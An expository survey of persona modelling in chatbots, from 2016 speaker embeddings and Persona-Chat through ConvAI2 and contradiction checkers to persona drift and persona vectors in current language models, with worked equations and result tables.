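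These judges also have biases, including a preference for answers in a particular position. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more varied, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random, so they had it grade each set separately instead.

Reply length can also bias a model's judgement in either direction. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models preferred padded replies, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was almost neutral.

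Judges also tend to favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models write medical conversations and then rank them. At every conversation length, the models as a group ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that most also favoured replies from related models.

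## The persona-based model of 2016

Researchers had given generated language a consistent personality before 2016, but they had to choose the settings themselves. Mairesse and Walker (2007), in *PERSONAGE*, built a program that recommends New York restaurants in a more or less extraverted manner. Extraversion is one of the "Big Five" personality traits used in psychology. The program's 29 settings are based on psychological findings, for example that extraverts talk more and introverts use more negations. With introverted settings, it produced "Err... it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad as the others." An extraverted recommendation of the same restaurant began "Basically, actually, I am sure you would like Le Marais" and praised the food twice. Three judges rated the extraversion of such recommendations from 1 to 7, and the average was 2.96 for the introverted settings and 5.98 for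 the extraverted ones.

Lin and Walker (2011), in *All the World's a Stage*, used the same program to imitate film characters. They counted features of speech in 862 scripts and compared each character with others of the same gender. The heroine of Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* uses far more fillers such as "um" than other female characters, so they set her filled pauses to the maximum and her stuttering to about half. For the researchers' own game, Annie's settings produced "he isn't my close friend, is he?", while those for Vincent from *Pulp Fiction* produced "he isn't my damn close friend". Walker, Lin and Sawyer (2012), in *An Annotated Corpus of Film Dialogue for Learning and Characterizing Character Style*, reported that people can perceive such lines as similar to the intended character. The subject matter came from a restaurant database or a game, so neither system could talk about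 anything else.

### Los Angeles, Madrid and England

Neural chatbots had the opposite problem: they could reply to any message but had no settled character. In March 2016, the five researchers behind Microsoft's mutual-information method, together with Georgios Spithourakis, tried to give them one. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) first shows how an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network contradicted itself after training on 25 million Twitter exchanges. The network answered "Where do you live now?" with Los Angeles, "In which city do you live now?" with Madrid, and a question about its country with "England, you?" It also gave its age as 16 and then as 18. *Teaching Machines to Converse* gives the same three places, but both ages are 16.

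Each answer is what Li and colleagues call a consensus of the people in the training data. Each may be a fair guess about the group, but the answers together may not describe any one person, as with "lawyer" and "doctor" in Google's subtitle model.

Li and colleagues define a persona as "the character that an artificial agent, as actor, plays or performs" in conversation. It combines identity, such as background facts, with a way of using language and a style of interaction. It also has to adapt, because an agent may need to show different sides to different people. Li and colleagues built one model of the speaker and another that also accounts for the person being addressed.

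### The Speaker Model

The Speaker Model gives each person in the training data a vector v, the speaker embedding. The encoder reads the message as usual. The decoder receives v at every word of the reply, together with its previous hidden state h(t−1) and the vector x(t) of the latest word. Each gate of the LSTM then has the form

gate = σ( A·h(t−1) + B·x(t) + C·v )

where A, B and C are tables of weights and σ squeezes each result to between 0 and 1. The input gate i, the forget gate f and the output gate o each have their own tables. So does the candidate content l, which uses tanh, a similar function with a range from −1 to 1. The memory cell c and the new hidden state follow as in any LSTM:

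c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · l

h(t) = o · tanh( c(t) )

Without the term C·v, this would be an ordinary decoder. Because v stays the same throughout a reply, C·v adds the same amount to a given gate at every word. In the model, two speakers differ only in these amounts.

Each person's vector starts as random numbers. Each time training reaches one of that person's recorded replies, it adjusts the vector, along with the rest of the network, to make the recorded words more probable. People who write similar replies get similar adjustments, so their vectors tend to end up close together. Li and colleagues did not label anyone's age, gender or country, which would have been extremely expensive for so many users.

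This also helps the model answer questions that a user never answered in the training data. Suppose two users sound British, but only one has answered the question "Where do you live?", by saying "in the UK". Training on that answer also makes it more probable for the other user, because their vectors are close.

A simplified example shows how a vector can change an answer. Suppose the decoder has to choose between "u.s." and "england", and without any speaker information it gives them scores of 2.0 and 1.5. If no other word is in the running, the softmax function gives "u.s." a probability of

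e^2.0 / ( e^2.0 + e^1.5 ) = 7.39 / ( 7.39 + 4.48 ) = 0.62

and "england" the remaining 0.38. Now suppose that a British user's vector adds 1.0 to the score for "england". The scores become 2.0 and 2.5, the probabilities swap to 38% and 62%, and the search picks "england".

The same shift may not be enough for a different question. If another wording gives "u.s." a score of 2.4 and "england" a score of 1.1, adding 1.0 raises "england" only to 2.1, so the model answers "u.s." for the British user. In the real network, the vector affects the scores indirectly, through the gates, so the size of the shift also varies with the message. Li and colleagues describe their models as a trade-off between a model of one person and a general model of conversation.

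They also re-ranked the N-best list with the bidirectional mutual-information score. The speaker vector affected p(reply | message) but not p(message | reply).

### Adapting to the person addressed

People talk differently to different people. In the sitcom *Friends*, for example, Ross often speaks to his sister Monica in a different way than to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. The Speaker-Addressee Model therefore combines two vectors, vᵢ for the speaker and vⱼ for the person addressed:

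V = tanh( W₁·vᵢ + W₂·vⱼ )

The decoder receives V at every word in place of v. Since W₁ and W₂ are different weight matrices, V is different when Ross speaks to Monica than when Monica speaks to Ross. The model can also handle two people who never talk to each other in the training data, as long as people with similar vectors do.

The Twitter data identified only the person replying, so the researchers tested this model on scripts from the sitcoms *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. The scripts contained 69,565 turns and 13 main characters. That is too little text to train a chatbot from scratch, so they first trained an ordinary network on film subtitles, then continued training it on the scripts with a new random vector for each character.

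The printed samples are answers to "Do you love me?" from eight combinations of speaker and addressee. All eight begin with "Of course", as does the answer from the network without speaker information, so in these samples the vectors changed only how the characters said yes. Three answers include the addressee's name, as in "Of course, I love you, Emily." Chandler's reply to Monica, whom he marries in the series, adds "I want to marry you", and Rachel's reply to Ross adds the stage direction "(kisses him)".

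### Perplexity and BLEU

For the Twitter experiment, the researchers chose 74,003 users who had each replied in at least 60 three-turn exchanges during the first half of 2012. The training set contained 24.7 million exchanges. It isn't clear how much text there was per person, because the paper gives an average of about 92 conversational turns, while 24.7 million exchanges would be about 334 each. The network had four LSTM layers and took about a month to train on one graphics processor.

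The test exchanges came from the same users over the next three months, so every speaker in the test already had a vector. Each message had only one reference reply, because extra references would usually have come from other people and mixed up the personas. With a single reference, BLEU scores are much lower than on Microsoft's earlier Twitter test set.

| | No speaker information | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
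|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU | 0.92 | 1.12 | – |
| Twitter, BLEU with re-ranking | 1.41 | 1.66 | – |
| TV scripts, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| TV scripts, BLEU | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.83 |
| TV scripts, BLEU with re-ranking | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.88 |

The fall in perplexity on Twitter means that the typical probability of the correct next word rose from about 2.1% to 2.4%. Knowing who is replying evidently helps to predict the reply, but some of the gain may come from the user's writing habits rather than facts about the user. If a user ends most tweets with "haha", a vector that makes "haha" more probable will improve perplexity even if it contains no information about where the user lives.

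BLEU rose in every comparison, although it is a poor guide to what people think of a reply. Li and colleagues report the Twitter gain with re-ranking as 11.7%, but a rise from 1.41 to 1.66 is 17.7%. The error affects their argument that speaker vectors help more without re-ranking because the vectors themselves make replies less bland, leaving less for re-ranking to do. With the corrected figure, the percentage gain is still larger without re-ranking (21.7% against 17.7%), but the gain in BLEU points is larger with it (0.25 against 0.20).

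The sample replies are better evidence that speaker information can make answers more specific. The ordinary network with re-ranking answered the question "What company do you work for?" with "I work for a company." The Speaker Model's answers for ten randomly chosen users included customer service, retail, a café and a gas station. One answer was still "I work for a company", and the researchers marked three others as poor, including "I don't know".

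Missing information about the speaker seems to be one cause of bland replies, but probably not the main one. On Twitter, speaker vectors alone raised BLEU to 1.12, while re-ranking alone raised it to 1.41. On the TV scripts, the vectors scored higher, at 1.82 compared with 1.70 for re-ranking. The paper doesn't report distinct-1 or distinct-2 for any of the models.

Adding the addressee made almost no difference to either score. Li and colleagues suspected that the scripts were too small a sample to show how particular pairs of characters talk.

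A separate group, Kottur, Wang and Carvalho, found even smaller gains on film dialogue in *Exploring Personalized Neural Conversational Models* (2017). They compared a version of the Speaker-Addressee Model that also gave speaker information to the encoder with a plain encoder-decoder, a hierarchical model (HRED) that used earlier turns, and a new model that combined earlier turns with speaker vectors.

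| Model | Perplexity | Perplexity after pretraining on subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder-decoder | 42.80 | 35.22 |
| With speaker and addressee | 42.74 | 35.01 |
| With earlier turns (HRED) | 42.30 | 33.95 |
| With both | 41.35 | 33.66 |

Kottur and colleagues give a margin of about 0.1, so without pretraining the first two models performed about the same. Earlier turns helped more than speaker identity did. However, the group had replaced names of people and places with placeholders, which removed many of the facts that distinguish one speaker from another. Random starting values also seem to have made the speaker vectors less useful. When the researchers instead started each vector from counts of the words its character used, perplexity fell from 42.74 to 42.16.

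### The consistency test

None of these scores measures whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, so Li and colleagues tested that separately. They wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should be consistent, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" "England" and "London" would be consistent, but "UK" and "Chicago" would not. Another pair asked "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?"

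For each pair of questions, the researchers collected the Speaker Model's answers for 20 randomly selected users, 480 pairs in total. Five online workers saw each pair next to the corresponding pair from the ordinary network with re-ranking, and judged which system was more consistent. They gave 2 points for a clear difference, 1 for a slight one and 0 for a tie. The researchers averaged the five scores and sorted the results back into five categories.

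Excluding ties, the Speaker Model was more consistent than the ordinary network in 56.7% of cases. Most of these wins were slight. The Speaker Model was clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and the ordinary network in 1.6%. Even if these percentages refer to all 480 pairs, that is only about 29 clear wins against 8.

The ordinary network was a stronger baseline than it might seem, because a consensus answer often carries little risk of contradiction. Li and colleagues give the example of "I'm not pregnant", which is consistent with any later answer about gender, while "I'm pregnant" is consistent only with the answer that the speaker is a woman.

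The result is still less certain than 480 comparisons would suggest. The paper doesn't give the number of ties, and if excluding them left fewer than about 215 comparisons, a 56.7% share could easily be chance. The comparisons also overlap, because the ordinary network has no speaker input and should have given the same answers for all 20 users. The test therefore probably contained only 24 different pairs of answers from it, and one contradictory pair could have given the Speaker Model up to 20 wins.

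*Teaching Machines to Converse* scores the test differently: each judge gives 1 point for a large difference and half a point for a smaller one. Out of a possible 5, the Speaker Model averaged 1.33 and the ordinary network 0.99, a gain of about a third. Both sets of figures favor the Speaker Model, but they aren't directly comparable because these averages were adjusted for how often each pair of answers occurred.

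The next table compares the ordinary network's answers with the Speaker Model's answers for two users whom Li and colleagues picked arbitrarily.

| Question | No speaker information | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are you from? | England, you? | I'm from England. | England, you? |
| In which city do you live now? | I live in Madrid. | I live in London. | I live in Jakarta. |
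| In which country do you live now? | England, you? | I live in England. | I live in Indonesia. |
| What is your major? | I'm majoring in psychology | Business. You? | Business, you? |
| What did you study in college? | English lit. | I did business studies. | Psychology, you? |
| How old are you? | 16 and you? | I'm 18. | I'm 18. |
| What is your age? | 18. | I'm 18. | I'm 16. |

The first user's answers all agree. The second user's vector produced a matching city and country, although nobody had told the network that Jakarta is in Indonesia. But the answers also give this user two subjects and two ages. Someone from England could live in Jakarta, but when asked "Where is your hometown?" for the same user, the Speaker Model answered "I live in Indonesia."

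The ordinary network also answered "England, you?" to the same question. The second user's vector was apparently strong enough to change the answers about city and country but not this one, much like the British user who became an American in the earlier example. The first user may look more consistent partly because England was already a common answer. Five of the ten randomly chosen users gave England or an English city as their home town, and Li and colleagues noted that the training data seemed to favour British users.

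A speaker vector makes some answers more probable for every question, but it can't check whether a new answer contradicts an old one.

### Manner of speaking

The consistency test covered facts, but a persona also includes a way of speaking. To test whether the Speaker Model captured this, Xing and Fernández (2018), in *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*, rebuilt it and trained it on *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. They had it reply to about 2.5 million subtitle lines as each of 13 characters. They then used an existing program to estimate Big Five scores from samples of 500 replies, and tested whether a classifier could identify the character from those scores alone.

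The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of each character's samples that it found. The highest possible score is 1.

| Source of the lines | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Speaker Model | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Original scripts | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The model's lines distinguished the characters better than chance, but lost much of the difference between them. The loss was greater for *Friends*, whose characters were also harder to distinguish in the original scripts. Xing and Fernández had removed the 100 most frequent replies that all the characters shared, so the characters would probably have been harder to tell apart in the full output.

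### Limits of a learned persona

Li and colleagues acknowledged that their gains were "not spectacular". They aimed to take the profile of any individual, without knowing in advance who it would be, and generate conversation that accurately imitates that person. The Speaker Model can't do this because it has vectors only for people in its training data. Adding a speaker would require training a new vector on that person's recorded replies. The Twitter users had been chosen because they had posted many replies.

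Four of the six researchers returned to this problem the following year. In *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models*, Luan, Brockett and colleagues (2017) wrote that persona-based agents were hard to build because conversation data from individual speakers was lacking. Their method also learned from other text connected with the speaker. According to Xing and Fernández, this included text such as blog posts, which a person may have produced in much larger amounts than recorded conversations.

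The personas also imitated real people. If the model had no example of a user stating an age or a home town, it generated a plausible answer from the replies of similar users. That answer could be wrong about the user even if it was consistent. The judges knew nothing about the users and couldn't detect such errors, so the researchers designed the test around consistency.

In the same month, Microsoft had a more public problem with another chatbot, Tay, which its research arm and its search engine unit, Bing, had launched on 23 March 2016. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

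Another limit is that the numbers in a speaker vector have no labels, so a developer can't look up a user's age or change one entry to make the user older. Training another network on the vectors can recover some information. Liu (2020), in *Modeling Dyadic Conversations for Personality Inference*, learned similar vectors for about 880 film characters, labelled the characters by hand for the Big Five traits, and trained a small network to predict the labels. Vectors that took account of the speaker, the addressee and the preceding message gave a 27% relative improvement in accuracy over word counts.

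Liu also found that the vectors were only partly stable. Liu split each character's lines into an earlier and a later half and learned a vector from each. The best method matched the two halves correctly 44% of the time, which is far better than chance, but most characters' later vectors were closer to another character's vector than to their own earlier one.

Generating dialogue with a chosen personality trait is harder than detecting a trait in existing dialogue, because the network has to learn how each trait value should affect its replies. Xing and Fernández built a version of the model that replaced the speaker vector with five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, on a scale from 1 to 7. This let them create characters who were not in the training data. They made five, each with one trait at 6.5 and the others at 3.5, and the classifier told them apart with an average F1 of 0.53, compared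 with 0.19 by chance. When asked "Do you love me?", the agreeable character replied "Oh I, I love you too", and the open character replied "You are beautiful!"

The test showed that the settings changed the language, but nobody checked whether people would perceive the extraverted character as extraverted. For the 13 sitcom characters, the trait scores produced less distinctive replies than the speaker vectors had, with an F1 of 0.23 for *Friends* and 0.30 for *The Big Bang Theory*. The five trait scores describe only personality, so a developer still could not give the character a name, a job or a home town.

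## From learned speaker vectors to written character profiles

The Speaker Model could imitate only people whose replies were in its training data, and nobody could read or edit what it had learned about them. Over the next two years, researchers tried to get around these limits by using more replies, other kinds of text, and finally short written descriptions.

### More data, other data and a fixed profile

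In *Conversational Contextual Cues*, Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues (2016) at Google collected 2.1 billion Reddit comments and learned a vector for each of the 400,000 most frequent contributors, who had each written at least 922 comments. Their network had to pick the real reply to a comment from 100 candidates, 99 of them random comments, rather than write its own.

With only the message as input, the network was right 49.2% of the time. Adding earlier comments raised this to 55.5%, adding the replier's vector instead raised it to 60.5%, and adding both raised it to 63.5%. Knowing who was replying therefore helped more than knowing the earlier comments, the reverse of what Kottur and colleagues found on film dialogue. Some of the gain from the vector may come from topic alone. Someone who writes mostly about basketball is unlikely to have written a random comment about gardening, and a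 vector can capture that without capturing much of the person's character. For new users, Al-Rfou and colleagues suggested starting with a random vector and adjusting it during the conversation, but they didn't test this.

Luan and colleagues addressed the shortage of conversations from any one speaker by also training on tweets that were not replies. They chose 20 very active Twitter users, used about 10,000 such tweets from each for training, and kept the users' conversations for tuning and testing. The network alternated between two tasks. In the first, it learned to reply from 4 million exchanges by other people. In the second, a separate encoder read one of the chosen user's tweets and the decoder had to reproduce it. Both tasks shared one decoder, so it picked up the user's wording while learning to answer messages.

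In the version that also used speaker vectors, perplexity on the users' real replies fell from 61.2 to 43.2, and BLEU rose from 1.31 to 2.25. The difference was much smaller in the human evaluation, where judges read five of a user's tweets and chose the reply that the same person seemed more likely to have written. The new model scored 0.514 on average and the old one 0.486, a statistically significant difference. Perplexity improved most for users with an obvious role. When imitating a technical support worker, the new model answered a login problem with "I'm sorry to hear that. Have you tried clearing your cache and cookies?" The old model only thanked the customer for the information.

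Both methods still needed a lot of one person's writing, and a new chatbot has no past conversations to learn from. In *Assigning Personality/Identity to a Chatting Machine for Coherent Conversation Generation*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017) instead gave their chatbot a small table of facts, which described a three-year-old boy named Wang Zai who played the piano.

One part of the system decides whether a message asks about the chatbot itself, as in "How old are you?" but not "How old is your father?", and which fact it asks for. The decoder starts from that fact, such as the age "three", and writes backwards to the beginning of the sentence, then forwards to the end, so the reply always contains the fact.

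The training data, 9.7 million pairs from Weibo, rarely contained the exact facts in the table. If a reply mentioned playing the violin, the system picked "violin" as the word most similar to "piano" and trained the decoder to build the sentence outwards from that word.

Qian and colleagues ran 240 tests, each with three questions about the same fact. All three of their model's answers matched the table in 60.8% of tests, compared with 2.1% for a plain sequence-to-sequence model. The plain model's low score is weak evidence that it contradicted itself, because it had no access to the table and could match it only by luck. Replying with the bare fact, such as "Boy", worked almost as well (58.3%). The special decoder mainly added variety, giving three differently worded answers in 33.3% of tests instead of 2.1%.

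A table can hold only the kinds of fact its designers thought of. To add four more, including hobby and employer, Qian and colleagues had to write 79 patterns by hand to find training examples. The system also could not work out what followed from a fact. They give the example of asking a small boy "are you married?", which takes common sense to answer.

### Persona-Chat

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, replaced the table with ordinary sentences. The group, mostly at Facebook, asked online workers to describe an invented character in five short sentences and showed them a single example, about a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. The workers wrote 1,155 profiles. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a randomly chosen character and trying to get to know the other. The resulting dataset, Persona-Chat, has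 10,907 conversations and 162,064 messages.

In an early trial, the workers talked too much about themselves, so the researchers told them to ask questions as well. In the best conversations, the workers used their profiles lightly. One worker, whose character had four children and loved *Game of Thrones*, mentioned that the family was just about to watch it.

People who are given a profile tend to repeat it, and a model can then find the right reply by matching words. To limit this, the researchers used software that rejected messages copying a profile sentence, and had another set of workers rewrite every profile without its main words. "I just got my nails done" became "I love to pamper myself on a regular basis", and a sentence about being on a diet became "I need to lose weight."

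The group tested models that write replies and models that choose one from the training data. The simplest model that wrote replies was a sequence-to-sequence network that took the profile, followed by the conversation, as one long input. The "profile memory" version stored each profile sentence as a separate vector, and its decoder attended to those vectors as it wrote.

The ranking version of profile memory used attention too. It represented the conversation so far as a vector q and the profile sentences as p₁, p₂ and so on, and computed

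q⁺ = q + s₁·p₁ + s₂·p₂ + …

The weights s add up to one and are larger for sentences that resemble the conversation. If the other person asks about pets, "I have two large dogs" might get a weight of 0.8, which moves q⁺ towards replies about dogs. Another version, the key-value network, also looked up similar conversations in the training data and mixed in their replies.

In the table, accuracy is how often a model picked the real next message from 20 candidates, and random guessing would score 5%. All the test profiles were new to the models.

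| Model | No profile | Original profile | Rewritten profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, perplexity | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Profile memory (writing), perplexity | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |
| Word matching, accuracy | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
| Profile memory (ranking), accuracy | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Key-value network, accuracy | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

Putting the profile in front of the conversation made the sequence-to-sequence model slightly worse. Its encoder had to fit both into one fixed-size state, and the profile was farthest from the reply. Encoding the profile as separate vectors and using attention over them avoided this problem.

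Most of the gain disappeared with the rewritten profiles. The models had evidently relied on shared words, even though the software blocked copying. Only the ranking version of profile memory clearly kept part of its advantage.

The researchers then had workers hold 100 conversations with each model and rate the models from 1 to 5. Afterwards the workers saw two profiles and guessed which one their partner had been using.

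| Partner | Fluency | Engagement | Consistency | Profile identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |
| Sequence-to-sequence, no profile | 3.17 | 3.18 | 2.98 | 51% |
| Profile memory (writing) | 3.08 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 72% |
| Key-value network, no profile | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Key-value network with profile | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Model trained on Twitter | 3.21 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 57% |

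The profile made the characters recognisable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it also made them more consistent, but this is doubtful, because the ratings varied so much between conversations that gains of 0.16 and 0.08 could easily be due to chance. The key-value network's loss of engagement is harder to attribute to chance.

The training data mattered more than the profile. Even without a profile, the models trained on Persona-Chat scored far higher for consistency than the Twitter model. But the test favoured them because it used the same kind of getting-to-know-you conversation they had trained on.

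### A persona that anyone can edit

The Speaker Model represented a persona as a list of numbers fitted to one person's replies during training, while Persona-Chat described it in a few sentences that the model received along with the conversation. A developer could read these sentences and edit them, for example by changing two dogs to a cat, to create a different character without retraining the model or needing recorded replies. Zhang and colleagues contrasted these explicit profiles with the "hard-to-interpret latent variables" of the earlier approach.

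Written profiles also have gaps. A five-sentence profile leaves out most facts about a person. If it doesn't mention a home town, the model has to make one up, and may give a different one later. Profiles also give little idea of how someone talks. A speaker vector can pick up frequent use of "haha" along with everything else, but a profile sentence like "I like to ski" doesn't show how the person writes.

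### The ConvAI2 contest

Persona-Chat became the basis of a competition in 2018. The organisers ranked the entries by automatic scores on 100 new profiles, and six of the top seven teams went on to a test with paid online workers. Each worker chatted with a model for four to six turns and rated how enjoyable the chat was from 1 to 4. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* gives the results. Accuracy is again the share of times a model picked the real reply out of 20, and a dash means the organisers report no score.

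| Team | Place on automatic scores | Perplexity | Accuracy | Enjoyment | Profile identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.1% | 3.11 | 90% |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.28 | 80.7% | 2.68 | 98% |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 64.8% | 2.44 | 79% |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.94 | 13.8% | 2.33 | 93% |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.01 | – | 1.92 | 46% |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 1.6 | 93% |
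| Key-value network of Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 55.2% | 2.44 | 76% |
| People | – | – | – | 3.48 | 96% |

The two teams that the workers rated highest, Lost in Conversation and Hugging Face, both used transformers trained first on large amounts of other text and then on Persona-Chat. Lost in Conversation built on GPT, an early OpenAI language model. Hugging Face's perplexity was only slightly more than half the next-best team's. ADAPT Centre, which used an LSTM with attention, came second on the automatic scores but last in the workers' ratings.

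The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.3 across the six finalists. Six systems are far too few to conclude that chatbots with better automatic scores are worse, and the organisers thought they had too little data to measure the relationship. The automatic ranking was also generous, because it placed each team by its best result on any of three scores.

The organisers reread a sample of conversations to find out why Hugging Face had lost. A common complaint was that its model asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began 107 replies with a word such as "what" or "how", while people did so only 12 times. Perplexity and accuracy don't measure this fault because they score each reply separately, as the continuation of a conversation between two people. Each question may be a reasonable reply even if a string of them feels like an interrogation.

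The chatbots also still contradicted themselves. One said it worked as a snowboard instructor and then that it worked for a food company. The organisers thought such contradictions probably lowered the scores of even the best entries.

### Checking replies for contradictions

In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network to catch contradictions. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To get many labelled examples from conversation, they had workers reduce each Persona-Chat profile sentence to a simple fact, such as (I, have pet, dog), and used software to match messages to these facts.

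Two sentences count as agreeing if they state the same fact. The researchers created contradictions by pairing sentences whose facts clash, such as liking and disliking cooking, or being short and being seven feet tall, and by changing numbers, such as turning three sisters into four. The training set has 310,110 pairs. The best network classified 88% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for one trained on an older collection drawn from image captions.

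The checker then lowers the scores of replies that contradict the profile:

new score = s − λ · (s₁ − sₖ) · c

Here s is the reply's original score, s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the replies ranked first and k-th, and c is the checker's confidence that the reply contradicts the profile, or 0 if it finds no contradiction. If λ and c are both 1, the top reply's score drops to that of the k-th.

In one example, the character loves country music, but the top reply, with a score of 0.261, was "yes . i do not like country though ." The next was "i hate country music . you ?" with 0.203, followed by the harmless "do you like country music ?" with 0.185. With k set to 5 for simplicity, the penalty for a certain contradiction is 0.119, the difference between the top score and the fifth reply's 0.142. The penalty lowers the first reply to 0.142 and the second to about 0.086, so the question now ranks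 first.

Welleck and colleagues tested this with k = 10 and the key-value network on conversations where 10 of the 31 candidate replies contradicted the profile.

| Subject of the fact | Contradiction ranked first, before | After | Real reply ranked first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessions and family | 32.5% | 9.0% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

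In live conversations, the share of replies that people marked as contradictory fell from 25% to 16%, after adjusting for how strict each person was. That difference is about as large as its margin of uncertainty, so the live test supports the method only weakly.

The checker compared replies only with the profile, not with the chatbot's own earlier messages, so a made-up home town could still change halfway through a conversation. It also left the underlying network unchanged, and that network still gave contradictions high scores. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) ran the same kind of test on three newer profile-based models and found them "highly insensitive to contradictory words". Later researchers tried to change the model itself. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes one such system, BoB, which used unlikelihood training, a method that directly lowers the probability of unwanted text.

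### Shallow facts and recitation

The ConvAI2 organisers criticised their own task as a "meet-and-greet" with shallow topics, in which a model could mention *Game of Thrones* without needing to know anything about it. Models often repeated profile sentences almost word for word, which makes a character easy to identify and dull to talk to. Workers who chatted with ADAPT Centre's model identified its profile 93% of the time and gave it the lowest enjoyment score.

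Some of the facts are also a poor basis for a lasting character. *Speaker Profiling in Multiparty Conversations* (2023) set aside statements such as "I just got my nails done" because they describe a passing state. People also seldom recite facts about themselves in ordinary conversation. In the 5.44 million Weibo conversations used for *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data* (2019), a script classified only about 16% as related to the speaker's gender, location or interests.

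Persona-Chat's designers had foreseen the copying, and the rewritten profiles helped. When Zhang and colleagues trained the ranking version of profile memory on rewritten profiles, its accuracy rose from 47.3% to 50.9% when tested on the original profiles and from 30.2% to 35.4% on the rewritten ones. At ConvAI2, the best ranking models also performed well on rewritten profiles, while the older key-value network did much worse. Recitation was partly a weakness of the models, then, and better training reduced it. The objection about depth still holds, because five sentences are too few to describe a detailed character, however they are worded.

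### Characters in current language models

Today's chatbots get their character from training and from written instructions. A large language model can imitate many kinds of speaker, and training on selected conversations and human preferences teaches it to act as a helpful assistant. A developer can then assign another character in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which serves the same purpose as a Persona-Chat profile but can be much longer.

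Neither method fixes a character permanently. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. At ten points, the researchers tested how well the model stayed in character.

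In both kinds of conversation, the models kept to their assigned characters less as the conversation went on, and the decline was faster when users asked for practical help. Their answers to personality questions and the wording of their replies both drifted towards what the same model produced with no assigned character. Larger models drifted less, but all seven were affected. Every conversation fitted easily within the amount of text the model could process, so lack of space wasn't the cause. A language model did most of the scoring, though its scores agreed substantially with those of a human rater.

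In 2016, a network without speaker information gave the consensus answer of the people in its training data. These models instead revert to a more definite character, the assistant they were trained to be. That can be an improvement, because the characters refused harmful requests more often as they faded. It is a problem when a tutor meant to teach by asking questions gradually starts giving the answers.

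*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists several possible explanations for persona drift, including that the instruction makes up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows, so attention to it weakens. Training may keep a model in character more reliably than instructions do. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated public meetings and measured how well a classifier could tell which participant a model was playing. Between early and late turns, the classifier's accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for models that had only instructions and 0.080 for models with additional training. The trained models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons.

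*SPASM* (2026) measures drift with a method close to the paired questions of 2016. Before each turn, it adds the same questions about the character to a separate copy of the conversation, so that the test doesn't affect what follows. It then compares the vectors of the new answers with those of the original ones. This assumes that answers with the same meaning have similar vectors. The method will miss contradictions if "I'm a doctor" and "I'm not a doctor" also have similar vectors.

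Other researchers look for character inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts with a trait, such as flattery, and a description of it. A program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, records the network's internal activity during the replies, and computes

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

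Adding this vector to a running model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it. The vector's strength also rises before the model writes a flattering reply, so it can serve as a warning. Anthropic tested the method on two small open models. Subtracting a bad trait after training worked but made the models less capable. Adding the trait during training, so that the model had less need to learn it from bad examples, reduced capability little or not at all.

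Li and colleagues had also used the name "persona vectors" for their 2016 speaker embeddings, which differ from Anthropic's vectors. A speaker embedding was a learned input that stood for one person, and the network needed it for every reply. Anthropic's vectors each stand for one trait, chosen in advance. They are directions that researchers find in the activity of a finished model, which runs without anyone adding them. Both kinds of vector, however, push the network's calculations in a constant direction at every word.

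Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same kind of subtraction to measure drift. They recorded the activity of three open models playing up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average across roles from the model's activity as its usual assistant. The resulting direction indicates how close a model is to its default character. Another language model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns.

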